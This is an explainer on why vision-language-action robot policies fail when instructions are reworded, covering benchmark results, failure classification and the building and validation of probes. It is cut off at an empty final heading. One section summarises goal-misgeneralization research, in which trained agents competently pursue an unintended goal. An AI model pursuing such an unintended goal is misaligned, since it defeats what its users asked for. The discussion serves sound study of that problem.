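# Locating the cause of rewording failures in instruction-following policies with probes and interventions

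## What is a rewording failure, and where in a policy could it arise?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of a robot doing tasks, each paired with a written instruction. One such instruction is "turn on the stove", from LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten simulated tabletop tasks in the LIBERO benchmark that share one scene containing a stove, a cabinet, a rack, a bowl, a plate and other objects. After training, a policy can do this task reliably but still fail when the instruction is "switch the stove on", even with the same scene and starting position.

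In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) wrote one alternative sentence like this for each of the ten tasks. The success rate of VLA-Adapter, a small VLA, fell from 94% with the training sentences to 56% with the alternatives.

A task's canonical instruction is the wording used in the training data. A rewording, or paraphrase, asks for the same outcome in the same scene in different words. A rewording failure is an episode that the policy would have completed under the canonical instruction but does not complete under the rewording. Policies sometimes fail whatever the wording, so Yin and Zhang run episodes in pairs with the same initial state, success check and random seeds, changing only the text. The effect of rewording varies a lot between models. On LIBERO-Para, a larger benchmark that also changes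 the wording and keeps the task, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports success rates from 51% to 82%.

The training data make this kind of failure possible. Yin and Zhang's training set for LIBERO-Goal contains 428 recorded episodes, totaling 52,042 time steps, but only ten distinct instructions. The policy sees many different wrist-camera images of the stove but only one wording of each request.

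### From sentence to movement

The model splits the instruction into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A vision encoder cuts each camera image into patches and produces a vector for each patch. Both sets of vectors go into the language model, which encodes the instruction. In every layer, an operation called attention lets a vector take in information from others, so the vector for "stove" can come to include information about the stove in the image. In most VLAs, the same layers encode the instruction and mix it with the image, though diagrams tend to show these as separate boxes.

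The vectors that carry the instruction onward from there are called the goal embedding. The action head (some papers call it the action expert) combines them with image features and the robot's state, such as the positions of its joints and gripper, and outputs a short sequence of actions called a chunk. In LIBERO, each action is seven numbers, of which three move the hand, three rotate it, and one opens or closes the gripper.

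The robot carries out some of the chunk, the cameras capture new images, and the whole computation runs again. So the goal embedding keeps changing during an episode even though the sentence stays the same. Errors also affect later steps, because a hand that drifts two centimetres early on gives the cameras a view that may not appear in the demonstrations.

VLAs differ mainly in how the action head gets at the language model's vectors. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-Adapter*, kept the two parts separate. Their language model has about half a billion parameters, and beside it sits a policy of 97 million parameters that they train from scratch. Along with the text and images they feed the language model some extra learnable tokens, called ActionQuery, which collect information on the way through. Each layer of the policy then reads the matching layer of the language model. If $A$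 is the policy's current draft of the actions, one layer computes

$$[\,\mathrm{CA}_1(A, C^{R})\cdot\tanh(g),\ \ \mathrm{CA}_2(A, [C^{AQ}, p]),\ \ \mathrm{SA}(A,A)\,]$$

Here $C^{R}$ is the language model's image and text features, $C^{AQ}$ is the ActionQuery features, and $p$ is the robot's state. CA is attention from the draft to outside vectors, and SA is attention within the draft. The number $g$ starts at zero, so training determines how much of $C^{R}$ passes through.

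π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, has no such seam. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, run the action tokens through the same stack of layers as the text and image tokens, with separate weights for the actions. At every layer the action tokens attend to the backbone's tokens, and information does not flow back the other way. By the count in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), the backbone has 3 billion parameters and the expert 18 layers, and one pass yields 50 actions. It produces them by flow matching, which starts from random noise and refines it into a movement over several steps. In its household version π0.5 first writes out a subtask in words and acts on that text rather than on the user's sentence, which gives wording one more place to do harm. Yin and Zhang's LIBERO experiments intervene on the instruction tokens themselves.

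NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) falls in between. Its language model encodes text and images together, and the system takes the vectors from that model's twelfth layer, a middle one. A separate transformer, also trained with flow matching, alternates between attending to those vectors (cross-attention) and attending to its own action tokens. A small decoder then turns the result into 16 actions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) reports that the action module in the later GR00T N1.7 has 32 layers and attends to language tokens only at every fourth layer.

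Wulff and Cangelosi also point out that in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, the action expert receives the instruction only through the backbone's vectors. A rewording can therefore affect the robot's movements only by changing those vectors. But "the goal embedding" refers to a different set of vectors in each design. Researchers can swap what enters a single policy layer in VLA-Adapter, while in π0.5 the instruction reaches the actions at eighteen layers, so after a swap at one layer the other seventeen still receive their original vectors.

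### Four explanations

Suppose the robot gets the instruction "switch the stove on" and the stove stays off. One explanation is that the encoder failed to preserve the goal, so the language model's vectors for the new sentence no longer separate the stove task from the other nine. In that case, no action head could recover the goal, and the fix would have to be on the language side, for instance a better encoder or more varied training sentences.

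Alternatively, the encoder may preserve the goal but shift its embedding in a way that the action head handles incorrectly. In a toy model, the goal embedding has two parts, $g$, which depends on the task, and $s$, which depends on the style of the sentence, and the action head computes $W_g\,g + W_s\,s$. If every training sentence has the same style $s_0$, the training loss constrains $W_s$ only through the product $W_s s_0$. A rewording that changes the style to $s_0 + \delta$ adds an error $W_s\delta$ to the action, and nothing in training keeps that error small. A suitable readout would still recover the goal from $g$. Real action heads are nonlinear and real embeddings do not split so neatly, but training on ten sentences still leaves many embedding directions unconstrained.

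The policy may also arrive at a different goal from the one requested and carry it out well. For example, the robot might grasp the bowl cleanly and place it on the stove because "put the bowl on the stove" is another of its ten tasks and shares a noun with the request.

Finally, the policy may have the right goal but fail to complete the movement. For example, the hand may go to the stove's knob but fail to turn it. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026), a study of synonyms for the landmarks in an instruction, reports a pattern of this kind, in which the policy still chooses the intended object but succeeds less often. It credits Fang and colleagues with an earlier, similar finding for paraphrases that rely on common sense.

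These explanations only partly compete, because some describe vectors inside the network (a lost or shifted goal) and others describe what the robot does (a well-executed wrong task or a fumbled knob). A shifted goal could land close to another task's vectors and lead the robot to put the bowl on the stove, or it could land slightly off and lead the robot to fumble the knob. Determining both where the fault arose and what the robot did therefore requires measuring the vectors as well as watching a video of the episode.

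### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

AI safety research has names for both kinds of behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent outside its training conditions keeps its skills but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that dies on the way or gets stuck shows a capability failure, in which the policy fails without competently pursuing any other goal.

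Their formal definition compares the probability of the agent's trajectory $\tau$ under two mixtures. $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ is its probability under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, and $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability under a mixture of policies that optimize nothing. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the intended reward is low and, on average, $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$.

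That definition belongs to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward, whereas the VLAs described here learn by imitating demonstrations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that covers any learning system. The model's behaviour in the new setting must fit some goal other than the intended one, and the model must also be capable of the intended goal there. A model counts as capable if a little tuning would get it to do the task well, and a change of prompt counts as tuning. Rewording experiments seem to meet this second condition almost automatically, since restoring the canonical sentence is a change of prompt. They must still show that the robot was competently doing something else, which excludes cases where it waves its arm about over the stove.

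Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not require the model to represent a goal internally, so a probe result cannot establish it without evidence from behaviour. The diagnosis also affects which fixes are likely to work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that measures which usually improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the goal is wrong, because they make the policy better at pursuing that goal. For example, more practice at turning knobs would help the robot that fumbles, but would do little for the one that has put the bowl on the stove.

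### Rewordings and changed-goal instructions

Much of the evidence about language in VLAs comes from instructions that change the goal, not from rewordings. For the stove task, Yin and Zhang pair the canonical sentence with a rewording, "switch the stove on", and with a changed-goal instruction, "put the bowl on the plate". The changed-goal instruction asks for a different outcome in the same scene, so a good policy should act differently.

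Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, put the distinction in terms of the action that success requires. Write $a^*(s,\ell)$ for the required action in scene $s$ under instruction $\ell$. They call a change of input a nuisance if $a^*$ stays the same and a counterfactual if $a^*$ changes. Rewordings fall under nuisance and changed-goal instructions under counterfactual. (Swapping two objects on the table under an unchanged sentence also counts as counterfactual, though it is no change of instruction at all.)

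In tests of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, every nuisance condition scored higher than every counterfactual condition within each group of tasks. In a typical counterfactual failure, the policy moves fluently but repeats a task from training. For example, when the instruction names a plate where the training sentence named a bowl, a fine-tuned π0.5 can still put the bowl on the cabinet. Across 381 probes of π0.5, 69% of the runs followed familiar behaviour like this, and only 4% collapsed into incoherent movement.

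Those figures come from probes that changed the requirement, so they don't show what happens after a rewording such as "switch the stove on". In 291 of the 381 probes, the familiar behaviour could not satisfy the changed requirement, whereas after a rewording it is exactly what the user wants. A policy that maps any sentence to the nearest training sentence and replays that task would fail many changed-goal tests and pass most rewording tests.

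Inference in the other direction fails as well. A policy that ignores language altogether is perfectly robust to rewording. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found its models largely insensitive to variations in the instruction, and further experiments traced this to a tendency to ignore instructions completely. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) puts numbers on the problem for LIBERO-Object, where, unlike in LIBERO-Goal, the layout of the scene usually gives the task away:

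| Policy on LIBERO-Object | Success, correct instruction | Success, wrong instruction | Change under one paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 96.4% | −1.6 points |
| OpenVLA (base) | 87.6% | 1.2% | −15.6 points |
| π0.5 | 98.0% | 32.0% | +1.0 points |

OpenVLA-OFT barely depends on the instruction, so paraphrasing it can do little harm. Base OpenVLA depends on it almost entirely, and its performance drops when the wording changes. π0.5 is an exception to this pattern, since it depends on the instruction a good deal but loses no measurable performance under rewording. A rewording score means little without a wrong-instruction score, and it is better to measure both in a scene that permits several tasks.

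Some studies mix rewordings with changes to the goal. Wulff and Cangelosi replace words with synonyms, which rewords the instruction, and reverse directions such as "left" and "right", which changes the goal. They also replace words with broader terms, such as "apple" with "fruit", and whether that is a rewording depends on how many fruits are on the table. The average effect of "language perturbation" over such a set would be weak evidence about the effect of rewording alone.

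Three tests can help locate the source of a rewording failure inside the policy. Researchers can decode the intended task by training a probe, a small classifier, on the network's internal vectors and checking whether it still identifies the task after a rewording. They can compare goal embeddings to see whether different wordings of one task produce the same embedding, or at least embeddings closer together than those of different tasks. They can also intervene by changing the goal embedding during a run, for example by copying in the vectors from a canonical run (activation patching), and measuring whether the robot's actions change as a result.

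## What do policies do when an instruction is reworded?

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,092 rewordings of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, roughly 400 per task. LIBERO-Goal suits this purpose because its tasks share one scene, so a policy has to get the task from the instruction. Chen and colleagues point out that in LIBERO's other three groups (Spatial, Object and Long), the layout usually identifies the task too.

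The test bed is narrow, though, since all 4,092 sentences ask for one of only ten tasks, all in simulation. Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (*CoBoVLA*, 2026) suggest that one could match each rewording to the closest of the ten original sentences and give that sentence to an existing policy. They did not test how well this would work.

### How LIBERO-Para varies the wording

Kim and colleagues vary the name of the object and the phrasing of the action, separately and in combination. They change the object in three ways: an added word ("gas stove"), an everyday synonym ("cooker") and a synonym that depends on context ("cooktop"). They change the action in ten ways. Some alter only a word or two, as in "carefully turn on the stove" or "fire up the stove". Others restructure the sentence ("go to the stove and turn it on"), and five make the request indirect, the most indirect being "the stove is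 still off". The three object changes, ten action changes and their thirty combinations give 43 types, most with about 100 sentences each. Most sentences change both parts (2,963), while 870 change only the action and 259 change only the object.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the sentences and screened them, with instructions to reject words that might name something else on the table, such as "dish", which could mean the plate or the bowl. Fifteen people then judged a sample of 205. A majority accepted 204 as asking for the same behaviour, but only 183 were accepted by at least twelve judges. The disputed ones were mostly indirect requests, such as "the stove is still off", which some listeners would take as a remark.

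Human checks of this kind matter because automatic screening can miss many rewordings that change the task. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, one author reread 240 rewordings that a language model had approved and judged that 78 changed the task.

### How much success the policies lose

Kim and colleagues tested seven configurations, none of which was trained on the rewordings, and ran each five times per sentence with different random seeds. The last two columns of the table below split the LIBERO-Para episodes by whether the sentence keeps the object's usual noun.

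| Policy | Canonical | Reworded | Drop (points) | Noun kept | Noun replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 | 89.4% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 | 88.5% | 56.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four LIBERO groups | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 | 90.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal only | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 | 80.2% | 46.1% |
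| π0.5, language model frozen | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 | 50.0% | 30.2% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 | 66.2% | 29.1% |

Canonical scores don't predict how well a policy handles rewording. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and VLA-Adapter are less than a point apart on the training sentences and almost 30 points apart on the rewordings. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* ran the test independently and got similar results, with 71.3% for π0.5 and 75.7% for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. The worst result is for SmolVLA, a small open policy that is not among the seven policies. Arora and colleagues measured it at 83% on canonical instructions and 8% on a sample of 200 LIBERO-Para episodes.

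Two comparisons in the table concern possible remedies. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks barely changed its drop in performance on reworded instructions, presumably because each extra task also came with only one wording. Freezing π0.5's language model, which might have preserved information about synonyms learned from web data, made the policy worse on both original and reworded instructions.

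Replacing the object's noun does the most harm, lowering success by about 35 percentage points on average across the seven configurations. Replacing the verb with a synonym lowers it by 16 to 18. Kim and colleagues plausibly explain the difference by noting that the training instructions use only one name for each object and that most objects on the table permit few actions, so a policy can often infer the verb from the noun. The noun isn't always enough, since three of the ten instructions mention the stove. Phrasing the action very indirectly is about as harmful as replacing the noun. Success averages 82.7% when the action phrase is unchanged and about 48% when a question or a hint replaces the command.

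### PRIDE: weighting success by difficulty

A plain success rate counts "carefully turn on the stove" and "is the range hot yet?" equally. Kim and colleagues therefore define a score called PRIDE, which gives more credit for success on rewordings that lie further from the original. It combines two similarities. Let $o_1,\dots,o_n$ be the content words of the original and $p_1,\dots,p_m$ those of the rewording, and let $e(\cdot)$ be a word's vector in a standard sentence-embedding model. Keyword similarity matches each original word to its closest counterpart:

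$$S_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\cos\big(e(o_i),e(p_j)\big)$$

Structural similarity compares the grammatical trees of the two sentences, $T_O$ and $T_P$. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one tree into the other (the tree edit distance, TED) and scales the count by the size of the trees:

$$S_T=1-\frac{\mathrm{TED}(T_O,T_P)}{|T_O|+|T_P|}$$

The paraphrase distance is then $\mathrm{PD}=1-(\alpha S_K+(1-\alpha)S_T)$, with $\alpha=0.5$ by default. An episode earns PD if the robot succeeds and zero if it fails. For the stove task, Kim and colleagues give these values:

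| Rewording | $1-S_K$ | $1-S_T$ | PD | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carefully turn on the stove | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 90.8% |
| turn on the range | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 71.8% |
| Is the range hot yet? | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 33.2% |

The structural distance of 0.38 for "turn on the range" looks like a mistake, because swapping one noun for another doesn't change the grammar, and everyday noun synonyms average only 0.05 on this measure. The automatic parser probably analysed "turn on" differently in the two sentences. PRIDE is more reliable as an average over many sentences than as a score for one.

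The benchmark-level PRIDE scores appear to be the total distance of the rewordings a policy succeeds on, divided by the total distance of all the rewordings, because π0.5 scores 65.4% even though no type of rewording has an average distance above 0.42. If so, a policy that succeeded on the first two sentences in the table and failed on the third would have a success rate of 67% but a PRIDE score of $(0.06+0.36)/1.07$, or 39%. VLA-Adapter has the largest gap between the two measures, with a success rate of 46.3% and a PRIDE score of 36.1%, so its successes are disproportionately on the easy rewordings. The gap for π0.5 is smaller, with a success rate of 71.4% and a PRIDE score of 65.4%.

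### Why other benchmarks show smaller losses

LIBERO-PRO, another benchmark that perturbs LIBERO tasks, includes a set of rewordings. When Chen and colleagues tested these rewordings on LIBERO-Goal, with 500 episodes per condition, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.4% to 94.6% and GR00T N1.7's from 94.2% to 93.8%. Losses of less than two points are hard to reconcile with a loss of 26 points.

The gap must come from the rewordings, since both groups tested the released π0.5 checkpoint on LIBERO-Goal. Chen and colleagues treat LIBERO-PRO's rewordings as changes that leave the policy selecting the same familiar movement, which suggests that those rewordings stay close to the training wording. Results within LIBERO-Para show a similar split, with π0.5 succeeding 88.5% of the time when the rewording keeps the noun and 56.0% when it doesn't.

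*Paraphrase Consensus* supports this explanation with a separate set of rewordings that preserve every object reference. OpenVLA-OFT loses 10.4 points on LIBERO-Goal with these rewordings. This is close to the 7.9 points that the version trained on LIBERO-Goal loses on LIBERO-Para when the noun is kept. But the older base OpenVLA loses 36.8 points with the *Paraphrase Consensus* rewordings, so some policies do much worse on reworded instructions even when the nouns are familiar.

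*LIBERO-Plus*, which perturbs language as one of seven factors, also gives milder results. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* ran the same six systems on the LIBERO-Plus language condition and on LIBERO-Para. π0.5 scored 86.0% on LIBERO-Plus and 71.3% on LIBERO-Para, GR00T N1.7 scored 83.9% and 74.3%, and the six systems averaged 84.3% and 70.9%. The ranking also changed, with Cosmos Policy second on one benchmark and fifth on the other. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar score for another policy, ABot-M0, which completed 1,289 of 1,537 language variants (83.9%), but cautions against taking this as evidence that the policy understands all variations in language.

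The scene probably matters here, because LIBERO-Plus covers all four LIBERO groups. *Paraphrase Consensus* found that rewording lowers the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on LIBERO-Goal, so averaging over the four groups would make the drop look smaller. The rewordings in LIBERO-Plus may also be closer to the training sentences, and an overall average can't separate the two effects.

Software errors can also distort these scores. LIBERO-PRO's released evaluation code takes the instruction from a file name, so the policy receives the canonical sentence even in tests of rewording. Chen and colleagues corrected this before running their tests. Arora and colleagues found the opposite fault in some copies of LIBERO, which supply reworded text as the standard instruction for five of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. On those five tasks, SmolVLA completed 37 of 50 episodes with the canonical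 sentences and 11 of 50 with the reworded ones. Logging the exact text that reaches the policy would reveal either fault.

### What the failed movements look like

Kim and colleagues also asked whether the robot fails on the way to the right goal or does something else. For each policy and task, they took the paths of the robot's hand in successful LIBERO-Para episodes, resampled each path to 50 points, and averaged them into a reference path. Averaging is reasonable for LIBERO-Goal because successful runs of a task all follow similar routes.

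They then compute a distance $d_i$ between every episode and the reference path by dynamic time warping, a method that lines up points on two paths so that the same route at a different speed still counts as close. If $\mathcal{S}_t$ is the set of successes on task $t$, the threshold is the largest distance among them:

$$\tau_t=\max_{i\in \mathcal{S}_t} d_i$$

A failure with $d_i\le\tau_t$ counts as execution-level, meaning the hand went roughly where it should have but the task didn't get done. A failure beyond the threshold counts as planning-level. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were planning-level, depending on the configuration. For π0.5, 26.2% of all episodes were planning-level failures and 2.4% were execution-level failures.

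The threshold is lenient, since a single roundabout success can raise it, yet most failures still exceed it. Kim and colleagues repeated the sorting with lower thresholds, at the 99th, 95th and 90th percentiles of the distances for successful runs, and most failures were still planning-level. This result was guaranteed, because lowering the threshold can only move failures into the planning-level group.

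A harder problem is that failed episodes often run until time expires. Kim and colleagues cut each path at the length of the longest success, but a robot that reaches the knob promptly, misses it and then drifts could still get a large distance. The measure also gives one number for the whole path, so it doesn't show when the hand left the route. It therefore can't establish on its own their claim that policies generate different trajectories "from the outset".

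A small distance also doesn't prove that the robot was attempting the right task. In three LIBERO-Goal tasks, the robot picks up the bowl and puts it on the plate, the stove or the cabinet, respectively. If it puts the bowl in the wrong place, whether the failure counts as execution-level depends partly on how far apart the destinations are. The distance uses only the hand's position, not its rotation or the gripper.

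### Misidentified or misread?

Kim and colleagues conclude from the sorting that rewording disrupts task identification. This doesn't follow, even if nearly all the planning-level failures are early departures from the route, because a policy could identify the task and misread it later.

In the toy model from the previous section, a rewording can leave the encoded goal unchanged while its shift in style adds an error $W_s\delta$ to the action every time the policy runs, including the first. The hand therefore leaves the usual route immediately, so the episode counts as a planning failure. The hand could also take this path if the encoder had lost the stove task altogether.

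Both accounts could also explain why new nouns hurt performance. The vector for "range" may fail to identify the stove, or it may identify the stove in a form that the action head can't use.

Kim and colleagues find a hint that identifying a task and carrying it out can fail separately. In the π0.5 variant with the frozen language model, execution-level failures are unusually common, at 12.5% of all episodes. They suggest that the frozen language model may identify the task correctly while an unadapted action expert lacks the precision to carry it out. But they did train the action expert in this variant. The variant also fails 21.4% of the time on canonical instructions, so poor control unrelated to rewording could account for many of those episodes.

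More could still be learned from the recorded movements. Kim and colleagues compare each failure only with successes on the same task, not with the other nine tasks, so they can't tell whether the robot competently did a different task, such as putting the bowl on the plate, or just wandered. Chen and colleagues did look for other demonstrated tasks in their failed runs, but mostly under instructions that changed the goal. Comparing failures with other tasks would show what the robot did after a rewording, but not which part of the network caused it. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* is similarly cautious and does not use success rates to classify failures as instruction, perception or control errors.

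Arora and colleagues could trace failures further because the language stage of their policy, CoBoVLA, passes on the task only as a short code that people can read. In 181 LIBERO-Para episodes, the language stage produced the code for the wrong task. The robot carried out that wrong task in 175 of them, so the fault lay in the language stage. Standard VLAs such as π0.5 and VLA-Adapter pass on unlabelled vectors, so researchers need a probe to find out whether those vectors still identify the stove task after a rewording.

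## How is a probe for the intended goal built and checked?

Researchers fit a probe after the policy has finished training, without changing the policy's weights. The probe takes one of the policy's internal vectors and predicts a label, here which of the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks the user asked for. A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the policy, so researchers spend much of their effort checking it.

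### Building the probe

*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a full procedure for building and checking the probe. The instructions in the paper change the goal (same scene, different object to pick up), but the same steps work for rewordings.

1. Choose a layer and the token positions to read from. Sentences vary in length and the probe needs a vector of fixed size, so Jiang and colleagues average the vectors of all the instruction's tokens, separately at each layer. In VLA-Adapter, Yin and Zhang instead record the seven instruction-conditioned vectors that enter the action policy.

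2. Run the frozen policy on each pairing of an image and an instruction, and save the vectors. Rescale every feature to mean zero and standard deviation one, computing both numbers from the training examples alone.

3. Label each vector with the task the user asked for, even if the robot went on to do something else. (A probe that learns from the executed task is also useful, but it predicts the robot's behaviour, mistakes included.)

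4. Fit a linear classifier. Softmax regression gives task $k$ the probability
$$p(k\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_k^\top h+b_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{10}\exp(w_j^\top h+b_j)}$$
where $h$ is the vector and each task has its own weights $w_k$ and offset $b_k$. Training makes the correct labels probable while penalizing large weights. Jiang and colleagues use a close relative, ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with the same kind of penalty and picks the class with the highest score.

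5. Score the classifier on examples that played no part in the fit. With ten equally common tasks, guessing gets 10%.

### Choosing the training and test sentences

For rewording failures, the probe should be trained only on canonical instructions and tested on rewordings. If the training sentences include "turn on the range", the probe learns from its label that "range" means the stove, but the action head had no such label in its own training. Training the probe on only the ten canonical sentences puts it in roughly the same position as the action head.

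It still has one advantage. Suppose a rewording moves the vector from $h$ to $h+\delta$, which changes the score for task $k$ by $w_k^\top\delta$. The penalty in step 4 pushes $w_k$ to zero in any direction in which the training vectors didn't vary, so a shift in such a direction leaves the probe's answer alone. The action head has no such protection, as in the earlier toy model, so a probe can recover the stove task from a shifted goal embedding that sends the action head astray. (Step 2 can spoil this, because it divides a feature that hardly varied across ten sentences by a tiny number, and a small shift then becomes a large one.)

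If the probe fails on the rewordings, one can train a second probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Success on the held-out rewordings would suggest that the information is present in a form that the first probe, trained on canonical sentences, does not detect.

How to split the data depends on the question. Holding out wordings tests whether a probe works on unfamiliar sentences for familiar tasks. A random split of LIBERO-Para would make this test too easy, because nearly identical paraphrases of the same type would appear in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole paraphrase types, or every sentence that contains "range", is a harder and better test.

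Holding out tasks works for a probe of a property that tasks share, such as which object to move, but not for a ten-way task classifier, which has no output for an eleventh task. Yin and Zhang hold out tasks to study wording. They estimate how canonical and reworded vectors differ on eight tasks, apply that estimate to the other two, and rotate through five such splits.

Holding out scenes tests whether the readout depends on the table layout. LIBERO-Goal has only one scene, so this test requires other data. Jiang and colleagues use ten LIBERO-Object scenes with six possible targets in each, which gives 60 combinations. A probe can only predict targets that were in its training data, so any test instruction it classifies correctly, such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", must also have appeared word for word in training with another scene. Their scores therefore show whether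 the target stays readable across scenes, but don't test rewording.

However the data is split into training and test sets, all frames from one episode belong in the same set. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so dividing an episode between the sets would mean testing the probe on images almost the same as those it was trained on.

### When a high score misleads

The policy receives the instruction as text, so we should expect its vectors to hold some trace of the words. In Jiang and colleagues' data, every instruction follows a single template, and a program that looked up the noun would name the target 100% of the time. Near-perfect probe accuracy shows that the target's name isn't completely lost on the way through the network, which is what they wanted to know, but it doesn't show that the policy worked out anything beyond the name.

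The usual check is to compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the words in each sentence. A bag-of-words classifier counts the words and ignores their order, and TF-IDF also gives less weight to words that occur in many sentences. The word classifier should be trained and tested on the same sentences as the probe. The most informative test cases are the rewordings that the word classifier gets wrong, since a probe that gets those right must be using something other than word counts.

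Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. They altered LIBERO-Goal instructions, mostly in ways that changed the goal, then predicted which task the robot would carry out. Predictions from surface wording were correct in 22 of 45 cases, and predictions from a readout of the policy's internal vectors were correct in 34 of 45. The vectors evidently held information about the robot's choice that the wording didn't supply, though 45 cases is a small sample. Because the label was the task the robot executed, not the one requested, the result doesn't show that the vectors preserved the request.

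TF-IDF is a weak baseline for rewordings because it treats "range" and "stove" as unrelated words. The vision-language model from which the policy started is a stronger one, since it may have learned from web text that a range is a stove. Jiang and colleagues probed their policies before and after fine-tuning and got near-perfect target accuracy both times, so the fine-tuning wasn't what made the target readable. But the earlier checkpoints were already robot policies, so this doesn't show how well a probe would do on the original vision-language model.

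Nonsense words are another useful control. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* replaces the name of a landmark with nonsense words. On one LIBERO-Spatial task, GR00T N1.7 completed 70.9% of episodes when a nonsense word replaced "ramekin", but only 12.8% when a synonym did, so success on that task isn't evidence that the policy understood the noun. The same control would show whether a probe ignores the noun and relies on other words in the instruction. For example, a probe may pick the stove task for "turn on the blicket" because only one LIBERO-Goal instruction contains "turn on".

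A probe can also identify the task from the image alone. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fitted logistic regression to the policy's image vectors, without any language input, to predict which of ten LIBERO-Object tasks was under way. Trained on about 500 samples and tested on about 100, the classifier was right 95.8% of the time. LIBERO-Object's layouts usually differ from task to task, and the samples came from different moments of the episodes, so both the layout and the robot's progress could reveal the task.

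A second *ReSteer* experiment separated these two sources by comparing two episodes with different instructions in the same scene. A linear probe could use the images to distinguish the episodes only after the grasp. A single shared scene like LIBERO-Goal's therefore removes visual cues to the goal only early in the episode, because a bowl in the gripper later indicates the task.

Restricting the probe to text positions doesn't solve the problem either, because attention has already mixed image information into them. Jiang and colleagues could identify the scene from the instruction tokens almost perfectly. It is safer to design the data so that the image doesn't predict the goal. Yin and Zhang take 100 opening frames, ten from each LIBERO-Goal task, and run every frame with all ten canonical instructions, with rewordings and with wrong-task instructions. Because every frame appears with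 every instruction, an image-only probe would score at chance. Where researchers can't pair the data this way, they need to fit an image-only probe and report its score.

### Could the probe have learned the labels by itself?

If 100 vectors are in general position in a space of at least 99 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate them perfectly no matter how they are labeled. Internal vectors typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so even a linear probe can memorize the labels of many examples.

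Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorize. Their real task was predicting parts of speech from a language model's word vectors. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Considering selectivity as well as accuracy can change which layer looks best. In the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second layer were substantially more selective.

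For instructions, a suitable control gives each distinct sentence a random label and keeps that label across images. Shuffling the ten task names would not work, since a probe learns "stove means task 7" as easily as "stove means task 3". If the test reuses training sentences with new images, a high control score indicates memorization. If the test sentences are all new, the probe can't predict their random labels and the control falls to chance, so the main protection against memorization is holding out those sentences.

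Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort the labels cost. Imagine sending the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors. In their online version, the data arrive in blocks that end at examples $t_1,\dots,t_S$. The sender pays the full price for the first block, fits a probe to it, uses the probe's predictions to shorten the message for the next block, then refits on everything so far:

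$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

$K$ is the number of classes, $x$ the vectors, $y$ the labels, and $\theta_i$ the probe fitted to the first $t_i$ examples. Without a probe, encoding which of ten tasks each of 100 rewordings expresses would take $100\log_2 10 \approx 332$ bits. If the task is easy to read from the vectors, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total number of bits is far lower. Probes on two layers might both reach 95% accuracy, one after 20 examples and the other after 2,000, and the first layer would then have the shorter description length.

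A comparison that requires no training avoids the memorization problem. Yin and Zhang compare the output for a rewording with the outputs for all ten canonical instructions on the same image, and count how often the nearest output belongs to the intended task. They apply this mainly to predicted actions, but the same calculation works on internal vectors. Because it weights every feature equally, it can miss a goal that only a few features encode, and in that respect it is stricter than a probe.

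### When a low score misleads

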